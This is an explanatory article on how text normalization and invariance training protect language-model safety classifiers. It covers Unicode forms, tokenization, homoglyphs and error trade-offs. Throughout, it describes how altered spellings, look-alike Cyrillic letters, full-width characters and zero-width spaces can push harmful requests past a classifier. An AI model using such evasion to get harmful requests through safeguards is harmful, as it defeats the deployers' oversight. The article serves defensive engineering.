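# Normalizing inputs or training invariance: two defenses for language model safeguards

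## How a message reaches a safeguard and a model

A safeguard classifier is a model, separate from an AI assistant, that judges whether a request to the assistant or a reply from it is harmful. Companies that offer assistants to the public run such classifiers because the assistant's own training does not prevent every misuse. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the company's classifiers for its assistant, Claude, as safeguards that check the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful.

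These classifiers process text, and people can write the same message in many ways. They can misspell it, type it in another alphabet, or paste it from a document that stores accents differently. Human readers can understand most of these variations and don't notice some of them, but the same variations may cause a classifier to miss a harmful request or flag a harmless one.

A company can defend against this in two ways. Canonicalization rewrites equivalent texts into one standard form before the classifier receives them. Learned invariance leaves the text unchanged and trains the classifier to give the same verdict for every equivalent form.

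### From letters to tokens

*TokSuite*, by Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), used the message "Can you please book a flight to Paris?" to test how language models cope with altered text. A person who types this message sees shapes on a screen. Unicode, the standard that most modern software uses for text, encodes characters, meaning abstract letters, digits and signs, and leaves the drawing to fonts. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard that sets out this principle, calls the drawn shape a glyph. Each character has a number, called its code point. The Latin letter a is U+0061, with the digits in base 16. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points, and version 17.0 assigns characters to 159,801 of them, according to Ullrich's *Unicode* (2025).

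Software turns the message's code points into bytes to store or send it. UTF-8, the usual scheme on the internet, uses one byte for each basic English character, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter and three for most Chinese characters. The Paris message has 38 characters, including spaces, and takes 38 bytes.

Most language models process text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, rather than directly as characters or bytes. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these pieces and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. In an example from *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), GPT-2's tokenizer turns "Tokenization" into two tokens, numbers 30,642 and 1,634. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and all its further computation starts from those vectors.

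Developers build the vocabulary mostly by counting how often words and fragments appear in a body of text. Common words get their own tokens, and the tokenizer builds rare ones from fragments. Which words are common depends on the text the developers used, so different tokenizers can split the same input differently. In the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, one Russian sample is 28 tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer and 14 with GPT-5's.

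A small typo can therefore change a model's input a lot. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "doctor" mistyped as "doctro". GPT-4o's tokenizer has a single token for the correct word but splits the misspelling into "doct" and "ro", so the two inputs have no token in common. ByT5, which uses one token per byte, receives the same six letters with the last two swapped.

### From tokens to a verdict

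Iris Content Guard, an openly downloadable classifier from the company Reflection, is a fairly typical judge. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (*Iris Content Guard*, 2026) built it from a language model by keeping the first 18 of its 32 layers and replacing the part that predicts the next word with parts that produce scores. It takes a user's request, with or without the assistant's reply, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 14 categories of harm, such as fraud or chemical weapons. By default it flags the text if any score reaches 0.5. The Paris message should score near 0 in every category and pass. Other safeguard models take a written policy along with the message and generate a written verdict, which requires more computation.

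Classifiers also differ in what text they judge and when. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of safety in Arabic language models, a safeguard can judge the user's prompt, the complete reply, or the reply token by token as the assistant generates it.

The deployer, the organisation that runs the system, decides what happens after a flag. Reflection intended its classifier for logged conversations, where flags help human reviewers decide what to read. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 instead passes a flagged query to a less capable model, so a user whose harmless query is wrongly flagged gets a weaker model's answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that this happened in June 2026 with the question "What is protein?", though the question no longer triggered the fallback by the time the article was published. Anthropic's *Improving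 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later reported an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

The threshold is also a choice, and a lower one catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Many safeguards are set to 0.5 more or less out of habit. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages, suggests that 0.5 is a poor choice. Two models trained specifically as safeguards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their best F1 scores at thresholds around 0.1. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught.

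### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful messages it misses. Ovalle and colleagues set the threshold for Iris Content Guard so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless requests in their test set, and it caught 78.6% of the harmful ones. At those rates, the classifier in the example would flag 50 harmless messages and about 79 harmful ones, so 50 of the roughly 129 flagged messages would be harmless. It would miss about 21 harmful messages, a false negative rate of roughly 21%.

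Harmful messages probably make up a much smaller share of real traffic. With 100,000 harmless messages and the same 100 harmful ones, the same two rates would produce 5,000 false alarms and catch 79 harmful messages. Few companies would accept that if each flag meant a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a system that refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or one message in 2,000. That figure includes correct refusals, but if nearly all the traffic is harmless, the false positive rate cannot be much higher.

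Adjusting the threshold only helps if the scores are spread out. The Reflection team prompted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, to act as a judge. It almost matched their classifier on F1 for requests (88.5% against 88.8%), but under the 5% limit it caught 46.6% of harmful requests, while the classifier caught 78.6%. The judge's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a threshold high enough to allow the harmless messages also allows many harmful ones.

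Changing the spelling of a message can change its score. If a harmful request scores 0.7 in ordinary writing and 0.4 in an unusual form, a safeguard with a threshold of 0.5 will catch the first version and miss the second, though both mean the same thing. Unusual spelling can also raise a harmless message above the threshold, so that the safeguard flags it by mistake. An error rate measured only on ordinary writing does not include these errors. Iris Content Guard is intended only for English conversation.

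### Two words that look the same

Replacing the Latin a (U+0061) in "Paris" with the Cyrillic а (U+0430) gives "Pаris", which looks the same in most fonts. Website operators know this pair of letters from impostor usernames. paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* describes someone registering as "admin" with a Cyrillic first letter. UTF-8 encodes the ordinary word as five bytes, 50 61 72 69 73, and the mixed one as six, 50 D0 B0 72 69 73.

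Unicode deliberately encodes such letters separately. They belong to different scripts, and many older encodings already distinguished them, so merging them would have broken conversion between old and new text. Linguists call these look-alike characters homoglyphs. *Data interference* (2025), a study of errors in text collections, gives examples of the word "love" in which some letters are homoglyphs, so an exact search for "love" would not find them.

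A keyword filter has the same weakness because it compares code points. The Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) and the Latin "a" (U+0061) have different code points, so a filter searching for "Paris" finds no match in the altered message.

A small classifier receives text as tokens. "Paris" is common enough to have its own token in many vocabularies, but "Pаris" with a Cyrillic "а" is not, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments, perhaps "P", "а" and "ris". That sequence rarely appears in the classifier's training data. Whether the classifier's score changes depends on how much the word contributed to it.

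A large assistant may receive the very same fragments and still work out the destination, since "book a flight to" leaves little doubt about what kind of word comes next and the model has met far more damaged text. Altıntaş and colleagues have some evidence on size. They trained language models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokenizer, and gave them easy multiple-choice questions in clean and in altered writing. Their measure is the relative drop in accuracy,

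(accuracy on clean text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on clean text.

On noisy English text, which includes look-alikes, typos and scanning errors, the drop shrank from 0.20 to 0.15 to 0.09 as the models grew. On text in decorative Unicode letters, it stayed about the same, at 0.57, 0.59 and 0.60. Size therefore seems to help with some changes but not others. These were general language models answering trivia, not safeguards judging harm, so applying the results to safeguards is an inference. Still, the results make it plausible that an assistant will understand and answer a message that its classifier has misread.

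Mixed-script words can also appear without bad intent. Uzbek is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software that reads scanned pages confuses the two. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) counts 359 look-alike errors in its test set, about half of them a single wrong letter in a word. A system that treated every mixed-script word as suspicious would flag people for scanning errors.

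### The kinds of change

Look-alikes are one of seven kinds of change that matter for a safeguard. The table gives a harmless example of each, and its last column shows the average relative drop for the fourteen main models in *TokSuite*, which have about a billion parameters each and differ only in their tokenizers.

| Kind of change | Harmless example | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative encoding | The é in "café" as one code point (U+00E9), or as e plus a combining accent (U+0065 U+0301) | Not measured |
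| Compatibility variant | "Ｐａｒｉｓ" in the full-width letters of East Asian typography | 0.57 (English) |
| Invisible character | "Paris" with a zero-width space (U+200B) after the second letter | 0.24 (Farsi), −0.01 (Chinese) |
| Look-alike character | "Pаris" with a Cyrillic а | 0.11 (English) |
| Another script | 巴黎, the Chinese name of Paris, typed in Latin letters as "Bali" | 0.60 (Chinese), 0.55 (Farsi) |
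| Misspelling | "Can you please book a flihgt to Paris?" | 0.15 (English typos) |
| Paraphrase | "I need a plane ticket to the French capital." | 0.08 (English) |

How strange a text looks to a person is a poor predictor of how much it lowers a model's accuracy. Anyone who knows the Latin alphabet can read full-width letters, yet a drop of 0.57 means that a model with 95 right answers out of 100 on clean text would fall to about 41. The paraphrase shares almost no words with the original but lowers accuracy very little. This is probably because training data contains a lot of ordinary rewording and hardly any full-width English.

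The effects also varied widely around these averages. For look-alikes, the drop ranged from 0.03 with the best tokenizers to 0.28 with the worst. Invisible characters did no harm on average in Chinese but did in Farsi, whose writers use some of them legitimately to control how letters join. Even a small misspelling can do a lot of damage if it produces another real word. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week led 6 of the 14 models to a wrong answer.

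Fixed rules can also undo some kinds of change more fully than others. Unicode's normalization forms merge alternative encodings and many compatibility variants, but a table of characters can't turn a paraphrase such as "the French capital" back into "Paris".

### Rewriting the text or training the judge

The deployer can run a program that normalizes text before it reaches the classifier, for example by replacing full-width letters with ordinary ones and removing stray invisible characters. The tokenizer of XGLM, one of the fourteen models in the comparison, has a similar step built in, and XGLM lost 0.07 on full-width text, while the average model lost 0.57. After normalization, however, the model can't represent the original styling, even when a user cares about it. Normalization also has to happen before the check. Ullrich warns that if a system converts characters after inspecting the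 text, a harmless-looking character can become a dangerous one that the filter never sees.

The deployer can instead leave the text unchanged and train the classifier on altered copies of its examples, each with the correct label. This preserves the message and can cover changes that no rule describes, such as paraphrase, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will handle any particular string correctly. A rule that replaces every Cyrillic а with a Latin a will always repair "Pаris", but it will also corrupt nearly every Russian message. Training the classifier on mixed-script words can avoid that damage, though the deployer has to test it to find out which of those words it handles.

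## What it means to treat two texts as the same

Both defenses depend on a decision about which differences between texts don't matter. The two encodings of "café" should get the same verdict, and so should "Paris" in ordinary and in full-width letters. Deployers who normalize make this decision when they write the rule, while those who train a classifier make it when they choose the training examples, often without stating it anywhere.

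### Equivalent texts

Mathematicians use an equivalence relation to describe which things count as the same. Here, x ~ y means that the deployer wants to treat texts x and y as the same. For ~ to be an equivalence relation, every text must be equivalent to itself, x ~ y must imply y ~ x, and x ~ y together with y ~ z must imply x ~ z. Such a relation sorts all texts into groups called equivalence classes, with each text in exactly one class.

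The last condition, transitivity, rules out some natural definitions of sameness. Suppose a deployer wants the same verdict for any two texts that differ by a single letter. "Cat" is one letter from "cot", "cot" from "dot" and "dot" from "dog", so "cat" and "dog" must get the same verdict. If adding or removing a letter also counts, longer chains connect every text to every other, and a classifier can meet the requirement only by giving every text the same verdict. The relation "encodes the same characters" is transitive, which is one reason alternative encodings are the easiest kind of change to handle.

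A canonicalizer is a function f that replaces every text with one chosen member of its class. Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, give two conditions: f(x) must belong to the class of x, and f(x) must equal f(y) whenever x ~ y. It follows that f(f(x)) = f(x), so applying f a second time changes nothing. This property, idempotence, is a useful test of a normalizer, but passing it doesn't show that both conditions hold. A function that replaces every message with "Paris" is idempotent and gives equivalent texts the same output, but it discards every message's content and so fails the first condition.

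An invariant classifier is a function g for which g(x) = g(y) whenever x ~ y. Learned invariance aims at this, and a classifier that achieved it perfectly would be doing the same job as a normalizer. The proof takes one line. Since f(x) is equivalent to x, an invariant g must satisfy

g(x) = g(f(x)) for every text x.

So every exactly invariant classifier g can be written as g(f(x)). Conversely, h(f(x)) is invariant for any classifier h, because f maps equivalent texts to the same string.

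Statisticians have long known a version of this result, which *On the Limits of Topological Data Analysis for Statistical Inference* (2020) credits to Eaton (1989). In *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that every invariant function can be computed from f(x) if and only if f gives different outputs to different classes. The output can be a code number for the class rather than a member of it. Their theorem concerns symmetries such as rotations, but the argument above needs only an equivalence relation.

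Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that, for rotations of a set of points, no canonicalizer is continuous once there are enough points, so a tiny movement of the points can make the standard form jump. Strings don't vary continuously, so this result doesn't apply to text. One could always define the standard form as the shortest text in each class, breaking ties by code point order. But computing it is difficult, because finding the standard form of a paraphrase requires something that understands the sentence.

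### What still separates the two defenses

Even if both defenses can produce the same verdicts in principle, they specify the relation ~ differently. A normalization rule defines it explicitly, so an engineer can look up whether the rule covers a particular character. Training examples give only instances of the relation, and the classifier has to generalize from them.

A normalization rule also makes a safeguard treat the texts it covers as exactly the same, while training usually achieves this only approximately. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) explains that training on altered copies minimizes the average error over the alterations, and a function can have a low average error without being invariant. A classifier that correctly classifies 99 of 100 spellings of a request has a low average error, but an attacker can still get the request through by using the remaining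 spelling.

Developers can instead penalize the classifier for giving different outputs to equivalent texts. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applies this idea to safeguard models, whose scores can change when an assistant's reply is reworded. But a model can avoid the penalty by giving every text the same output, like the "Paris" function. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained only for consistent answers to paraphrased questions learned to say "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. The remedy was to add a second term to the training objective that rewards correct answers.

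Normalization also replaces the original text before the classifier receives it, whereas invariance training leaves the input unchanged. A developer who uses training can therefore decide later that mixed scripts are worth detecting. If the model's verdict is exactly invariant, it can't depend on the difference between two versions of a text, but the model's other outputs can.

Chemistry is an unusually clean comparison because chemists know exactly which strings are equivalent. SMILES, a notation for molecules, writes ethanol as "CCO" or "OCC" depending on the starting atom, and standard software can pick a canonical version. Models without special preparation tend to do better with the canonical strings. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) asked OpenAI's o3-mini-high to match the atoms in two strings for the same molecule. The model scored 69% when the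 strings started at a random atom but otherwise followed the canonical rules, and 52% when they were fully random. *MolecularIQ* (2026) also found lower accuracy on non-canonical strings, and suggests that models often memorize patterns in the notation.

The advantage of normalizing mostly disappears when developers control the training. *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) compared two models trained over repeated passes on about 12 million molecules. One saw the same canonical string for each molecule every time, and the other saw a new spelling on each pass. They performed nearly equally, and the model trained on varied spellings was slightly more robust to non-canonical input. This suggests that normalizing helps most when a deployer can't retrain the model. Safeguards are harder than molecules, though, because nobody has a complete list of the ways to write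 a request.

### Collisions

A collision happens when a defense treats two texts with different meanings as the same. A rule that strips accents turns the Spanish "años" (years) into "anos" (anuses), so a question about someone's age can reach the classifier as a question about anatomy.

Suppose a defense converts 100 messages, 90 harmless and 10 harmful, into the same string. The classifier receives identical input each time, so it must give all 100 messages the same verdict. It will miss the 10 harmful messages if it allows the string and raise 90 false alarms if it flags it. Even the best verdict is therefore wrong 10 times, regardless of the classifier's size or how much data it was trained on.

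Changing the threshold doesn't help either. Within the merged group, allowing everything gives a false positive rate of 0 and a false negative rate of 1, and flagging everything gives the reverse. Flagging a random share p of the messages gives, on average, a false positive rate of p and a false negative rate of 1 − p. The two rates always add up to 1, which is no better than guessing. A deployer who considers a missed harmful message more than nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag the whole group, but this only changes which errors the system makes.

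For a whole system, the same reasoning applies to each class in turn:

total errors ≥ the sum, over all classes, of the smaller of (harmless texts in the class, harmful texts in the class).

The bound also holds for learned invariance, since the derivation assumes only that merged texts get the same verdict. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derives a general form of the bound for attackers who can alter inputs and computes it by matching inputs from different categories. In the example, each of the 10 harmful messages can be paired with a harmless one. Any classifier gets at least one message in each pair wrong, which again gives at least 10 errors.

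Normalization can do damage when it turns two entire inputs with different meanings into the same text. Merging two words does no damage if the rest of the sentence shows which one the writer meant. Even when two entire inputs merge, a later component can tell them apart if it also receives the original text.

### Stability and fidelity

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) presents a defense built around this trade-off. The system replaces each word with a representative of its group, then trains an ordinary classifier on the result. In the paper's terms, an encoding is stable if altered versions of a sentence become the same encoded sentence, or at most a few, and it has high fidelity if a classifier can still do its job with the encoded text. Giving every sentence the same code would be perfectly stable, but the classifier could not tell the sentences apart. Leaving every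 sentence unchanged would keep all the information the classifier needs but offer no protection against altered inputs.

One defense was designed for typos. An attacker could make one change to each word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter, or by swapping two neighbouring letters, as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions under these rules.

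The most stable grouping puts any two words that share a typo into the same group. "At" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" and "about" can both become "abot", so all three words go in one group, even though "at" and "about" share no typo. Since "at" and "about" are both common, merging them loses a lot of information. Jones and colleagues therefore also tried a balanced grouping, which keeps "at" and "about" apart but puts some typos of the rarer "abet" in the wrong group.

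They tested both groupings on six text classification tasks, using BERT, an early language model, as the classifier.

| System | Average accuracy on clean text | Average accuracy under typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% at most |
| BERT trained on examples with typos | 83.1% | 12.2% at most |
| Typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% at most |
| Most stable grouping, then BERT | 72.7% | 70.0% |
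| Balanced grouping, then BERT | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The figures for the two groupings count a sentence as correct only if the classifier gets every permitted version right. This can be checked because most sentences have only a few possible encodings. The other systems were tested with a limited search for damaging typos, so their true worst-case accuracy is probably lower than reported. The comparison is somewhat unfair to training, since that system was trained on only four randomly altered copies of each example. The balanced grouping loses 10.1 points on clean text, and a safeguard using it would incur that loss on all its ordinary traffic.

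How much information a grouping can safely lose depends on the task. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a program that tests whether a number is even can merge 2 and 6, but one that needs the remainder after division by 3 can't. A safeguard that scores many categories of harm has the same problem, because a merge that is safe when scoring fraud may hide a distinction that matters when scoring weapons.

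Later work attached guarantees to individual texts instead of merged groups. *CERT-ED* (2024) aims to guarantee that a classifier's verdict on a given text will stay the same under any set of up to r edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word. This avoids the chain from "cat" to "dog", because texts near the boundary between two verdicts get no guarantee. But deleting "not" is also a single edit, and a guarantee that covers it may preserve a verdict that should have changed.

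### Too sensitive or too invariant

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied this danger in images of handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes when the digit hasn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the digit has changed. They examined a model proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test images, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn them into different digits. The model's labels matched those of human readers on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that changes of that size leave the digit the same.

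Nobody can expect a perfect measure of sameness, because constructing one is as hard as solving the original classification task. Such a measure would always place inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels, so anyone could classify a new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. Similarly, a rule that merged exactly the equally harmful texts would already be a perfect safeguard. Practical rules are therefore limited to narrower kinds of sameness, such as treating texts as the same when they differ only in encoding.

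Text classifiers show the same trade-off. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained BERT to ignore synonym substitutions in a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Training cut the success rate of attacks with synonyms, which should not change the answer, from 36% to 11%. But it also raised the success rate of attacks with antonyms, which should change the answer, from 56% to 63%, as the model became more likely to ignore words that mattered.

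To remedy this, Chen and colleagues trained models on both kinds of pair, pulling a sentence's internal representation towards that of its synonym version and pushing it away from that of its antonym version. The better variant cut the success rate of antonym attacks to about 34% and of synonym attacks to about 26%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Both rates are lower than with normal training, but the one-sided method protects better against synonym attacks. Chen and colleagues also tried toxicity detection, the task closest to a safeguard's, but left it out of their results because adding toxic words defeated the models almost every time, which left no trade-off to measure.

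Larger models have the same problem. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave altered programming problems to six leading models of the time. When they changed one quantifier, which changed what the program had to do, only 54% of the solutions reflected the change. Solutions from reasoning models reflected it less often than those from their ordinary counterparts.

### The two arguments

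The argument for normalizing has three premises. If they all hold, changing the form of a message can't change the safeguard's verdict, and no legitimate user loses anything.

1. The rule covers the change. People can invent new spellings after the developer has fixed the rule.
2. No legitimate text depends on the difference. A character that is clutter in an English message may be part of correct spelling in Farsi.
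3. Every component receives the same form. If the assistant receives the original while the classifier receives the normalized text, the assistant may answer a request that the classifier never judged.

The argument for training needs different premises.

1. The examples represent the changes that users will make. Developers can include only the changes they have thought of, and a determined attacker will look for the rest.
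2. What the classifier learns transfers to unseen changes. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found that models trained on altered copies failed to learn genuine invariance, although *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found mild transfer to unfamiliar images.
3. The classifier can still tell harmless text apart. If most of the oddly spelled examples in the training data are harmful, the classifier can learn to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of harm.

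## Unicode normalization and the removal of invisible characters

Deployers who normalize text rarely write all the rules themselves. Unicode defines four normalization forms, and Java, Perl, Windows and many other platforms have functions that compute them. Each form meets both conditions for a canonicalizer. But the people who chose the equivalences behind these forms were thinking about storing and comparing text, so a deployer still has to check which equivalences suit a safeguard.

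### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two strings as canonically equivalent if they represent the same abstract characters and should always look and behave the same when software displays them correctly. The two encodings of "café" are one example. Another is the ohm sign (U+2126) and the Greek capital omega (U+03A9), which have separate code points only because some older character sets had both. A Korean syllable is also canonically equivalent to the sequence of letters that make it up.

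Compatibility equivalence covers all canonically equivalent strings. It also covers strings that represent the same abstract characters but may look or behave differently, such as "Ｐ" and "P", "①" and "1", "i⁹" and "i9", or a non-breaking space and an ordinary one.

A deployer who picks a normalization form chooses one of these relations and whether to write accented letters as single code points or as plain letters plus combining marks. In the names of the forms, C stands for composition, D for decomposition and K for compatibility. The Unicode Consortium's FAQ page *Normalization* lists the only three characters whose four forms are all different, including ẛ, an old-fashioned long s with a dot above.

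| Form | Relation | Accented letters | Result for ẛ (U+1E9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | Canonical | Split | U+017F U+0307 (long s, dot above) |
| NFC | Canonical | Combined | U+1E9B |
| NFKD | Compatibility | Split | U+0073 U+0307 (ordinary s, dot above) |
| NFKC | Compatibility | Combined | U+1E61 (ṡ) |

### The algorithm on one letter

A capital D with one dot above and one below can be encoded in four ways. Software can store a D that already has the upper dot and add the lower one, store a D that already has the lower dot and add the upper one, or store a plain D followed by the two dots in either order. A program that compares code points treats these as four different strings. The table shows how NFC handles the first.

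| Step | Code points |
|---|---|
| Input: Ḋ, dot below | U+1E0A U+0323 |
| Decomposition | U+0044 U+0307 U+0323 |
| Reordering | U+0044 U+0323 U+0307 |
| Recomposition | U+1E0C U+0307 |

Decomposition looks up each character in a table and replaces it with its parts, repeating until no character can be split further. For example, Ḋ becomes D and a dot above.

Reordering sorts combining marks by a number called the combining class. The dot below has class 220 and the dot above has class 230, so the dot below moves to the front. Ordinary letters have class 0 and stay in place. Marks with the same class keep their order, because changing it would visibly change which one is closer to the letter. An E with a grave accent above a macron therefore stays distinct from an E with a macron above a grave accent.

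Recomposition goes through the string from the front and merges pairs that a single code point can represent. D and the dot below become Ḍ (U+1E0C). Unicode has no code point for a D with both dots, so the dot above remains separate. All four encodings of the letter end up as this same pair. NFD omits recomposition and keeps the three code points from the row above.

NFKD and NFKC work the same way, except that their decomposition table also contains compatibility variants, which recomposition doesn't restore. For example, NFKC splits the ligature "ﬃ" into the letters "ffi" and doesn't recombine them.

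Normalizing to NFC takes little computation because most text is already in that form and software can usually confirm this with a quick check. Text that contains only ASCII characters, as much English text does, is the same in all four forms. However, joining two normalized strings doesn't always produce a normalized string. For example, "a" and a combining circumflex are each in NFC, but together they should become "â". A safeguard that normalizes a reply piece by piece as the assistant generates it can therefore miss equivalences where the pieces meet, unless it also processes the characters around each join.

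Normalization can also lengthen text. According to the Unicode Consortium, NFKC turns the single Arabic character U+FDFA, which stands for a phrase of blessing, into 18 characters. A deployer who limits message length should therefore apply the limit both before and after normalization. A library that implements an old version of Unicode leaves characters added since then unchanged, even if a later version would decompose them.

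### What NFKC merges and what it leaves

NFC has almost no side effects, but it does little for a safeguard. It handles the alternative encodings but leaves full-width and decorative letters unchanged. NFKC handles those letters too. The table compares the two forms with NFKC_Casefold, which the Consortium defines for comparisons that ignore case.

| Text | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold |
|---|---|---|---|
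| "café" with a separate accent | café, with a single é | café, with a single é | café, with a single é |
| Ｐａｒｉｓ | Unchanged | Paris | paris |
| ﬁle, with a ligature | Unchanged | file | file |
| 𝖘𝖔, in mathematical letters | Unchanged | so | so |
| Henry Ⅳ, with a single character for the numeral | Unchanged | Henry IV | henry iv |
| Pаris, with a Cyrillic а | Unchanged | Unchanged | pаris, still with a Cyrillic а |
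| "Paris" with a zero-width space | Unchanged | Unchanged | paris |
| 2⁵ | Unchanged | 25 | 25 |
| 1½ | Unchanged | 11⁄2 | 11⁄2 |

NFKC completely removes the full-width variation that was so damaging in the tests by Altıntaş and colleagues. It also converts circled letters, mathematical alphabets and half-width Japanese characters to their standard forms.

Normalization leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged because both relations concern which character a code point represents, and appearance doesn't determine that. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), a guide for designers of programming languages and tools, gives the identical-looking Latin A, Greek Α and Cyrillic А as an example of characters that are confusable but not equivalent. To handle them, software needs a separate table of look-alikes, which it uses to compute a string's skeleton.

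Zero-width characters also survive NFKC, but NFKC_Casefold removes them. It combines compatibility normalization with case folding, which maps capital and small letters to a common form. It also deletes every character that Unicode classes as default-ignorable, including the zero-width space, the soft hyphen, the joiners and the tag characters.

NFKC_Casefold covers the most changes, but using it for everything also causes the most collisions. "US" and "us" become the same word. In German, full case folding replaces ß with ss, so advice to drink alcohol "in Maßen" (in moderation) becomes identical to advice to drink it "in Massen" (in huge amounts). A safeguard may well need to distinguish these two complete messages.

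### The meaning that NFKC destroys

The last two rows of the table show how NFKC damages numbers. It turns 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. It decomposes the character ½ into 1, a fraction slash (U+2044) and 2, so 1½ becomes "11⁄2", which reads as eleven halves. A question about taking 1½ tablets then reaches the classifier as one about taking five and a half. Similarly, a concentration of 10⁻³ becomes "10−3", which looks like a subtraction.

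*Proposed changes to Unicode properties and reports for source code handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2022) lists technical notations that use superscripts and subscripts. NFKC changes the meaning of some more than others. It turns the calcium ion Ca²⁺ into "Ca2+", which chemists often type anyway. But xₖ₊₁, the next term of a sequence, becomes "xk+1", which looks like the current term plus one, and f⁽⁴⁾, the fourth derivative of a function, becomes "f(4)", the function's value at 4.

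Python applies NFKC to variable names before comparing them, so names that look different can refer to the same variable. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a program calculates gravitational acceleration with a vector called 𝒓 and its length, called r. Because NFKC converts 𝒓 to r, the line that stores the length overwrites the vector, and the function returns a single number instead of a vector.

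These losses matter less to a classifier than to an assistant. A homework question about 2⁵ is as harmless as one about 25, so a classifier should treat them the same with or without NFKC. But an assistant that receives the normalized question will give the wrong answer. Quantities matter to a classifier mainly when the harm depends on the amount, as with medicines and some chemicals. A deployer who cares about those cases can run a few extra rules before NFKC, such as writing 2⁵ as "2^5" and putting a space between the 1 and the ½ in 1½. These rules don't reduce coverage, because the superscript characters still disappear.

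None of the four forms removes accents, so "años" remains distinct from "anos". Some engineers remove them by computing NFD and deleting every combining mark, often to clean up text with dozens of accents stacked on each letter. This is tolerable in English, but it corrupts Hindi, which writes many of its vowels as combining marks. Deleting them turns कुल ("total") into कल ("yesterday" or "tomorrow"). Limiting the number of marks on one letter is a safer way to deal with stacked accents. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a standard for detecting deceptive text, allows no more than four nonspacing marks in a row in the display names in email addresses, and never the same mark twice in succession.

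### Where the Consortium would use each form

The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, "especially where there are security concerns". An identifier is a string that names one thing, such as a username, web address or variable name. NFD and NFKD are mostly useful inside programs. The Consortium adds that NFKC and NFKD lose information, but that programs can use them for loose matching.

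*Unicode Normalization Forms* states more emphatically that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because they may remove distinctions that are important to its meaning. The Unicode Consortium compares them to converting everything to capitals, which helps a program find matching words but should not be done to the document itself. *Unicode Source Code Handling* applies the same principle to programming languages, which can treat equivalent variable names as the same but should not silently normalize text in quotation marks.

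A message to an assistant is arbitrary text, so on this advice NFC is the most that a deployer should apply to the assistant's copy. NFKC is defensible for the classifier's copy, which no one displays or edits and whose purpose is close to loose matching, as long as the deployer accepts the errors with numbers. NFKC_Casefold is harder to justify for a language model's input, because the model has learned from text with capitals and can use them. It makes more sense for a keyword list, where the program should apply it to both the list and the message.

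NFC also loses some information. Older standards encoded some Chinese characters twice with small differences in shape, and the Unicode Consortium notes that even NFC merges them. Writers can preserve the difference by adding a variation selector, an invisible character that indicates which shape to display, but a filter that deletes invisible characters will remove the selector and lose the difference.

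### Invisible characters with a job to do

Deleting invisible characters is a separate decision from choosing a normalization form. A zero-width space can split a word into fragments that rarely appear in a classifier's training data, and attackers used invisible characters in a 2026 phishing campaign. Deleting them all is therefore tempting, and it takes only one line of code.

A filter can remove some of these characters before classification without changing the meaning of the text. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "therapist" with a soft hyphen (U+00AD) in the middle, which appears only if the word breaks there at the end of a line. The word joiner (U+2060) only prevents a line break. People paste such characters from web pages without knowing it.

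The marks that control writing direction in Hebrew and Arabic text are almost as easy to handle. They change the order in which letters appear on screen, while a classifier receives the letters in the order they are stored. But deleting the marks can scramble the displayed text, so a deployer should keep the original for human reviewers.

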